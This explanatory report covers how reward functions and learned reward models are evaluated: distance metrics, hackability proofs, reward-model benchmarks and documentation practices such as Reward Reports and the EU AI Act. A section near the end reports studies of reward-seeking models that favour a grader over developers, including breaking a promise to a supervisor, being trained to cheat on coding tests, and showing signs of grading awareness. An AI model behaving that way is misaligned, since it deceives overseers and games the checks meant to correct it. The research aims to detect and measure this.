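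Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC (61% of the variation in regret), 0.782 for DARD (61%), 0.856 for VAL (73%) and 0.873 for VAL with a different way of measuring size (76%). VAL is clearly better, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, even in environments small enough to calculate everything exactly.

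### How close is close enough

The proofs don't provide a usable threshold. EPIC's bound is:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the reference's rewards. K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. For the van, K is 4, the root-mean-square reward under function A is 2 and γ is 0.5, so the regret is at most 256 × D. The largest possible regret is 5.33 points, the difference between shuttling forever and never leaving the depot. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.02, which requires a correlation above 0.999. K grows with the number of possible moves, so the bound is even weaker in realistic environments. The functions that worked well in the maze were 0.03 to 0.1 from the true reward, so this bound is far too cautious to use as a pass mark.

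Even a tight bound on regret may not be enough, because a small share of the range can be a serious loss. In the driving example with a crash return of −1,995, the best policy averages 10 and the worst −1,995, a range of 2,005. A guarantee that regret stays within 1% of this range would allow a car that never leaves home, which loses 10 points (0.5%), and one that crashes on every hundredth trip, which loses 20 points (1%). An evaluator should first decide which failures are unacceptable, then calculate how many points they lose, and then work out what distance would exclude them.

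Estimation error can make equivalent reward functions look far apart. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, on a scale where opposite functions are 2 apart. A shaped copy of the reference has a true distance of 0, but its estimate was 0.90. A function with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random function 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. The order was right, but a score of 0.90 would look alarming on its own. Evaluators who estimate distances this way should include a shaped copy of the reference as a control and compare the other scores with its score.

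### Why almost any substitute can be gamed

A stricter standard would be that improving a policy by the substitute's standard never makes it worse by the reference's. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so the substitute need not reflect every difference, as long as it never reverses one.

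Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, because the kitchen, the only room left out, is worth no more than either counted room.

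That holds only if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The robot's reward gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but they are worth 0.6 and 1.5 to the owner, so the reward is hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary all their probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equal. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds for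 only the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the substitute, because those policies can still vary a little in every direction.

For a finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable substitute usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each action occurs in each state, not all lie on one line. The condition fails for three policies that clean the attic never, half the time and always, so any reward that distinguishes them must rank them in that order or its reverse. The paper also proves that a slightly wrong model of the environment will generally reverse the order of some policies, even when the reward is right. This matters when evaluators use a learned model to calculate a DARD or STARC distance.

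Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so people should test the resulting policies before using them. They also acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a reversal worth a millionth of a point the same as a fatal crash, and optimisation may never find the policies involved. Taken alone, the theorem shows only that demanding zero reversals is hopeless. STARC's upper bound is more useful here because it limits the loss from any reversal.

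An evaluator sometimes needs even less than that. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies several distances, including one that is zero whenever two functions have the same best policies. That distance suits someone who will only run the best policy in a known environment, but it would be zero between Path and Cliff on a grid where the agent can't slip.

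### Low average error, large loss

Developers usually test a learned reward function on data similar to its training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this shows accuracy only on such data, and that optimising the function changes which situations come up. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error on the training distribution doesn't ensure low regret.

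A reward model can have a small average error and still produce a very bad policy. If a model learns from 10,000 recorded trips, one of which cut through a building site and crashed, it might value every trip correctly except that one, to which it gives 20 points instead of −50. Its average error is then 70 / 10,000 = 0.007 points per trip. But a successful trip earns only 10 points, so a policy trained on the model will drive through the building site every time and get −50 instead of 10, the largest loss possible. If the bad trip were one in a million, the average error would be a hundred times smaller, but the loss would be the same.

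Low error limits the loss if the data contain enough of every kind of trip. If each kind makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, choosing the trip with the highest learned value loses at most ε/p. Here that limit is 0.007 × 10,000 = 70 points, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee a loss below 1 point, the average error would have to be under 0.0001. Mirage was almost perfect on the steps an expert takes, and it fails for the same reason.

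Recent theory for language models addresses the same gap between the data and the trained model's later behavior. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures it as a statistical divergence between the reward model's training data and the policy's own responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the difference in true reward from training on one reward model instead of another. The bound is a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the two reward models' scores on the base model's responses. The constant is always finite for a model with a limited vocabulary and response length, but it can still be enormous, as the building site example shows.

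### Sparse data and current use

All these distances average over many steps, and real data seldom contain enough. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested how missing moves affect EPIC. They added random shaping to a constant reward of 1 and removed it with EPIC's formula, repeating this 1,000 times. The result was the same every time with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

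Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over states that follow one another in the data and adds terms to cancel the shaping that this averaging leaves behind. They prove that the upper limit on the remaining error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, provided the data include nearly all the moves the environment normally produces.

They then tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward function came from, by comparing it with functions from known agents. The 28 tests covered games, robots and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. Its gain over EPIC was nine percentage points for StarCraft II with the game's own scores (76.5% against 67.4%), but often only one or two. Identifying agents is quite a different task from judging whether a reward function serves anyone's interests.

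Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these tests because it requires estimating the values of states, which they consider almost as much work as training a policy. That seems slightly overstated, since VAL needs the values for only one fixed policy and doesn't have to search for a good one. But in a large environment a neural network has to learn those values, and its errors bring back some of the uncertainty that these distances were meant to avoid.

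EPIC remains in use despite its known weaknesses. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists EPIC, DARD and STARC and recommends such distances for datasets that include true rewards. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses EPIC during training to control how far apart learned functions are. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that score images, and finds that fine-tuning brings them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. The paper overstates what EPIC does when it describes it as capturing only differences that affect optimal behaviour, because the two traffic-light functions have a positive EPIC distance and the same best policies.

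*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* instead uses EPIC to study how language models revise their reward functions. Later rounds of revision seem mainly to adjust the weights, which probably explains why each extra round brings less improvement.

A large distance is harder to interpret when the function wasn't learned from data generated by the reference. In the maze, the methods had learned from data generated by the true reward, so a large distance meant that learning had failed. A function written from scratch can be far from the reference just because it contains helpful bonuses that aren't potential-based shaping, which EPIC doesn't remove. A large distance is a good reason to inspect such a function, but not enough to reject it.

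## Testing reward models learned from human preferences

Measuring how far a reward function is from the right one requires a reference reward function, and nobody has one that can score answers to whatever a user might ask. Developers of language models therefore train a neural network, called the reward model, to serve as the reward function. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this setting, the whole response is the trajectory and its score is the return.

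Developers test a reward model on human comparisons held out from training, counting how often it scores the preferred response higher. This is the most standardised way of judging a reward function, because anyone can run any reward model on the same comparisons and publish the result.

### From comparisons to scores

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual training method. It uses the same formula as for choices between two clips, with each response's score, r, in place of the clip's partial return. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of this loss:

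loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding 10 points to every response to one prompt doesn't change these figures, so the comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

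Developers use the reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, often with the PPO algorithm, developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

The standard measure, accuracy, is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model gets right. When there are no ties, it is TAC on a different scale. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls accuracy the primary metric for reward models and explains that people use it largely because it requires only labels, not the true reward.

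### The main benchmarks

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt in chat, reasoning and safety, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark no longer separates good reward models well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven reward models with average scores from 86.7% to 93.6%.

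RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in the 2025 paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Top model's score |
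|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority answer, checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires, checked by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the original prompt and not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
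| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, checked by hand | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, which is 84.1 for this model. Because the domains have different numbers of prompts, one ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one focus prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, scored 79.5. Newer models may have scored higher than both. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used the benchmark in June 2026, testing judges on every domain except ties.

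The ties domain tests the scores themselves as well as their order. Suppose the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 5 points, green 4 and beige 1. The gap between right and wrong answers is 3 points and the spread among the right ones is 1, so the model passes. If red scored 9, accuracy would be the same, but the spread would be 5 points and the model would fail. Training on those scores would push the language model towards answering "red" every time.

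Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same language model, so the wrong answers are mistakes a model actually made. The best reward model tested, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, compared with 68.6% for a group of language models judging together. Athene-RM-70B picked the correct response in 69% of the checkable pairs.

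Other benchmarks are narrower. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and resist style bias, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on the preferences of individual users.

### Whose preferences the labels record

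Most labels in RewardBench 2 record which responses programs, language models or the researchers judged to be right, not which ones people preferred. Malik and colleagues chose this approach partly because preferences are subjective. A high score shows that a reward model can recognise errors, but it reveals little about whether the model favours the tone, length or advice that users prefer. The safety labels do involve a value judgment about which requests a model should refuse, and the researchers tried to be conservative where users might disagree.

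PPE's votes record the preferences of 6,120 people who chose to visit one website. About 55% of the conversations were in English. People outside a conversation had no vote on it, and their interests may matter most in the conversations that Frick and colleagues removed because a filter flagged them as potentially harmful.

Disagreement among the voters also limits the score a reward model can reach. If 75% of users prefer the same response in each pair, a reward model that always sides with the majority will match 75% of the votes. Two randomly chosen users will agree on only 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). A score of 66.6% might be mediocre or close to the maximum, and we can't tell which from a single vote on each conversation.

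### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

Developers want to know how good a language model will be after training on a given reward model. Frick and colleagues measured this directly. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each reward model's choices to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred response in each pair. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models without knowing which was which.

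The best trained model scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, a gap that means the best would win about 56% of votes between the two. The untrained model scored 1,178. Four of the nine reward models produced a language model that ranked slightly below the untrained one, though the differences were within the margin of error. The table lists five of these results alongside the RewardBench averages from the 2026 table.

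| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1,189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 1,176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1,172 |

The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the best language model of the five. Frick and colleagues likewise found a negative correlation between RewardBench and the Arena results. Their own benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with those results, and its best predictor was accuracy on the human votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. They attribute this to training, which exploits any weak spot in the reward model.

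With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measures' results are probably partly due to luck. The benchmark's votes and the final votes came from the same website, so the result shows that the benchmark predicts what that site's visitors like, which may differ from what other stakeholders want.

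Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes by simulating the preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

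share kept = (J(trained on the copy) − J(start)) / (J(trained on the true reward) − J(start))

If training on the true reward would raise J, the average true reward, from 2 to 6, and training on the copy raises it to 5, the share of the possible gain kept is 0.75. Accuracy had a correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

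Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models. In best-of-N sampling, 113 of them chose among 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests, and their results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Malik and colleagues also trained language models with PPO on 17 reward models. A very low benchmark score was a warning sign of poor training results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the language model they were used to train. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than simply download the model.

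| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wen and colleagues correlated ranks and the others correlated the values themselves. They also depend on the range of reward models tested. Results are easier to predict across 113 models of very mixed quality than among a few good ones, and developers usually have to choose among good ones.

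The newer, specialised benchmarks haven't solved this. *PRMB* had a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results in counselling, only slightly above the 0.63 for RewardBench 2, and it measured success by how closely responses resembled a counsellor's own. *Personalized RewardBench* had rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, though the older datasets it was compared with did worse.

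### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. If a language model's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training has little basis for making some more likely than others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this separation as the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the current language model. It proves that the minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time rises tenfold.

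A reward model can rank responses correctly but score plausible ones almost the same, because most of the spread in its scores comes from responses the language model hardly ever gives. For example, it might score nonsense at −1 and two plausible answers at 0.50 and 0.51. Multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't help, because developers normally put them on a common scale before using them.

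In the paper's main experiment, an existing reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five other reward models on its judgments, varying how many of the compared responses came from the language model they were about to train. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
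|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Even training on the true reward was slower at first than training on one of its imperfect copies, because the true reward's variance was only 0.256. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately squeezed model, and the researchers note that accuracy isn't always a bad sign.

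In this case the reward model is aligned and the problem is in the training. With best-of-N sampling, which only picks the output with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Accuracy also matters more the longer training lasts, because the early gains from an inaccurate reward model can level off and reverse.

The last two columns of the table point to a second problem, which is that a benchmark contains responses from other models. The first reward model is the worst of the four on the benchmark, but it is more accurate than the second or third on the responses it would have to score in training. Those responses change as training proceeds, which is how a low average error can lead to a large loss. In the paper's experiments with several language models, the best reward model also depended on which language model it was training.

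Wen and colleagues seem to contradict part of this. When they replaced the benchmark's responses with ones from the language model they were training, accuracy didn't consistently become a better predictor. One possible reason is that they created errors by reversing labels at random, which would reduce accuracy on all kinds of responses alike, while real reward models have systematic blind spots. For PPO, the most informative comparisons were between very good and middling responses, probably because training soon makes the middling ones rare. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the best measure's correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.64 to 0.69.

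### Looking inside a learned reward function

If an evaluator can't tell from accuracy what a reward model responds to, they might examine the network itself. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this on small image-based tasks. They guessed what a network was using from saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each part of the image changes, and then tested the guess on images made by hand.

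In one task, an agent earns 1 point for moving onto a goal block, which it then covers. The saliency map suggested that the network did not use the goal's position before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, giving 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if not. When they removed the goal from the image, the network gave almost 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it gave almost 0 although the agent had just reached the first.

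This rule is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary data, but it would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that destroyed the goals, because the agent would be rewarded for destroying them. In the video game Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the on-screen score, which changes when the player earns a point. Both networks learned to rely on the wrong cues even though they were trained directly on the true rewards, which is easier than learning from people's comparisons.

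A reward model that relies on a wrong cue can still produce a good policy. Agents trained on the faulty goal rule did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even with two goals present. Saliency maps show every change in the output, including those that don't affect the best behaviour, such as doubling all the scores. They are most useful for suggesting trajectories to test.

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so an evaluator can read them. *R-Align* (2026) compared two scores for such models on a dataset called HelpSteer3. Accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained on them, while a stricter score that also checks whether the reasoning holds up correlated 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which makes a low correlation more likely, and the models tested included the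 researchers' own. Still, the result suggests that a correct verdict reached through bad reasoning is a useful warning sign. However, a written reason may not be the real cause of a verdict.

Other recent work looks inside the language model being trained. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two findings from Anthropic's reports on its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and suppressing that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These methods can show that the trained model is taking the reward model into account, but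 not whether the reward model is right.

### When the trained model knows what its grader wants

Watching the trained model is a less reliable check for capable language models, because they can work out what an evaluator is looking for. A robot that learned to walk badly, by contrast, will still walk badly in front of an evaluator. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test or a monitor. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-meaning one.

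The summary that accompanied the paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* in July 2026 describes a user asking a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt isn't a reliable test, because models may recognise the trick and choose whatever makes them look good. The researchers instead changed what the models believed. They trained a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is:

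gap = rate of f when the grader wants it and the developers don't − rate of f when the developers want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents must include two opposed parties. If they mentioned only the grader, a model that aims to help users might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

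They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
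| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who saw only the late checkpoint's 9% would have called that checkpoint honest. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Good behaviour in such a test may therefore reflect the model's beliefs about the test, so it is weak evidence that the training reward function was sound.

The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained two of them to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method also mostly identified which party each of three other models had learned to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

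The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents described an automated code grader, so the study doesn't directly show how models respond to a reward model trained on human preferences. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, and they warn that finding no gap in a new model might just mean the documents failed to change its beliefs.

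They also suggest measuring the gap repeatedly during training. A sudden rise might indicate that the grader had begun to reward something the model recognised as contrary to the developers' wishes. Repeated measurement would then use a test of the trained model to test the reward function, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

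## Recording the evaluation so that others can check it

Two evaluators can run the same tests on a reward function and reach different verdicts because one of them dropped an awkward question or lowered the pass mark after seeing the result. Nobody else can tell unless the evaluator wrote down what happened. An informal check becomes a documented procedure when the record includes:

- the stakeholders, and who answered for them
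- the tests, chosen before anyone knows the results
- the pass mark for each test, also chosen in advance
- every reward function tried, including the rejected ones
- enough detail about the task for someone else to repeat the calculations

The list of rejected functions matters because a bad function is more likely to pass by luck when a designer tries several. Suppose the pass mark is agreement with 12 of 15 judgments. A function that agrees with the stakeholders on only 60% of all possible pairs has a 9% chance of passing. If a designer tries ten such functions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 61%. A report that mentions only the function that passed would make it look sound.

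### What published papers leave out

Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and termination conditions (the rules for ending an episode). Without those details, nobody can calculate a return reliably.

Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers with missing details also tend to have worse reward functions, but they haven't tested this. The one paper with no missing details doesn't fit the pattern, because its reward function was among the seven that ranked crashing above staying parked. So a full description doesn't show that a reward function is sound, but it does make flaws easier to find.

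### Reward Reports

The most detailed proposal is the Reward Report, a document that designers keep updating while a system is in use. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups, so that outsiders could audit design choices and challenge them in court. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a template with six sections.

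| Section | What the designers write down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward function is in use and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to monitor and known ways to game the reward |
| Institutional interface | The stakeholders, any interests left out of scope and how people can contest decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers chose the terms and their weights, how they measure each term, and details of the algorithm and data |
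| Evaluation | The test environment, the results, how far they apply to real use and the standards the system has to meet |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, which events trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes with the reasons for them |

The log is the main difference from earlier formats such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time. However, the template has no field for comparing the function's ranking of outcomes with the stakeholders' ranking, so a designer could complete every section without testing alignment. It also has no field for listing the reward functions that the designers rejected.

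Gilbert and colleagues published four example reports. One covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and draws on Meta's documents and correspondence with its designers. The fields on measurement and engineering tricks are blank. Meta hadn't announced how often it would retrain the model or which events would prompt a review. The report is also unclear about what the system optimises, since one section lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as performance metrics and another describes the reward as minimising safety risk.

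Filling in the template exposed a weakness in the feedback. Users of the larger version reacted positively only 4% of the time, and they flagged about 1% of messages as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people may react only to exceptional messages, so the chatbot could be much worse than it appears from the feedback.

Another example covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site that has run since 1997. Its formula is short enough for anyone to understand. The rank of a film's predicted rating makes up 90% of its score, and the rank of its recent popularity makes up the other 10%. According to the log, popularity was not part of the formula until version 4.0. A third report describes MuZero, a game-playing program.

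The fourth describes a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, software in which automated cars smooth the traffic near a motorway exit. Its reward at each step is:

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

Here v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second, and h is each automated car's gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds. A collision ends the episode but has no separate penalty. According to the report, the constant 25 discourages collisions because it is added fewer times in a shorter episode.

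The ordering test shows how weak that deterrent is. If every gap is at least one second, the reward per step is v, up to 25. Traffic that flows at 25 metres per second and crashes halfway through the episode averages 12.5 points per step over the full episode. Traffic that flows at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) throughout without crashing earns 12, so the function scores it below the traffic that crashes. The report doesn't mention this problem, but readers can find it because the report prints the equation. They can also find an arithmetic error in the description of the simulation, which gives 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds in an hour instead of 18,000.

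### Questions for reward models and a sketch for designers

Reward models need different questions, because people's comparisons determine the scores and no designer writes the weights. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, group theirs by the stages of training:

- Data: who made the comparisons, did they follow their instructions or their own values, and did developers treat disagreement as noise or as information?
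- Model: which biases does the reward model inherit from the language model it started as?
- Optimisation: do the changes in the trained model match the written instructions given to the people who made the comparisons? Should a comparison about healthcare count the same as one about food?

Lambert and colleagues object to the usual practice of calling a reward model good whenever the language model trained on it performs well. They want developers to specify which preferences a reward model should and shouldn't contain, even if this lowers performance in the short term. They also suggest tests, such as comparing its scores for potentially harmful and neutral texts, and searching for strings of text that get unexpectedly high or low scores. They raise good questions to investigate, but they don't say what results would count as passing, and most of the questions would take a research project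 to answer.

For hand-written functions, Knox offers a "sketch of possible best practices" with four steps:

1. Choose the simplest set of outcomes that separates degrees of success from failure, and find a per-step version of each that adds up to its total for the trajectory.
2. Combine them in a formula with adjustable weights. Knox recommends a weighted sum, and trying stubbornly to make it work.
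3. Adjust the weights until the function orders outcomes and lotteries as you do.
4. Evaluate.

Designers can return to an earlier step whenever they learn something new. Knox presents the sketch as unvalidated and lists validated best practices as future work. The third step relies on the designer's ordering, so other stakeholders must be involved in the fourth, which the sketch describes in a single word. The fourth step also needs new judgments that were not used in the third.

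### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring part of such a record. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical file for a high-risk system must contain, including:

- what the system is designed to optimise for
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- why the performance metrics are appropriate
- foreseeable unintended outcomes
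- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out a similar list for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Their developers must also state what the model is designed to optimise for. If the model poses a systemic risk, they must describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results.

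Neither annex requires developers to list the objectives they rejected or to ask stakeholders whether the chosen objective is right. A developer could arguably describe what a system optimises in one sentence, which would not give anyone enough information to calculate a return.

Much of this isn't yet in force. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a research note updated in October 2026, states that the Act will take full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

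AI companies can also voluntarily sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), which commits them to keeping the required documentation up to date and giving relevant information to firms that build on their models. Laboratories and standards bodies don't appear to have a more specific requirement for reward functions.

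### A complete record for the driving example

The record below is invented, but its calculations use the tests from earlier sections. The reward function gives a taxi 10 points for arriving and deducts 0.1 points per minute of delay once a trip has started. A parked taxi scores 0. The three versions differ only in the return for a trip that crashes halfway.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Driverless taxis in one town, with trips of 10 km |
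| Task description | One decision per second, no discounting; an episode ends on arrival, at a crash or after two hours |
| Stakeholders | 20 passengers, 20 residents and 3 of the operator's staff; nobody answered for cyclists |
| Judgments collected | Rankings of four safety outcomes (arrival, parked car, 10% chance of a crash, certain crash) and of four ways to get past a housing estate; 12 further pairs, held back, on which all the groups agree |
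| Consistency | Everyone answered two questions twice, and 81 of the 86 repeated answers matched |
| Pass marks, set in advance | All six pairs of safety outcomes correct; at least 75,000 km per collision; all 12 held-back pairs correct; no pass mark for the estate, where the groups disagree |
| Version 1 (crash −50) | Safety TAC 0.67; 55 km per collision; fails both tests |
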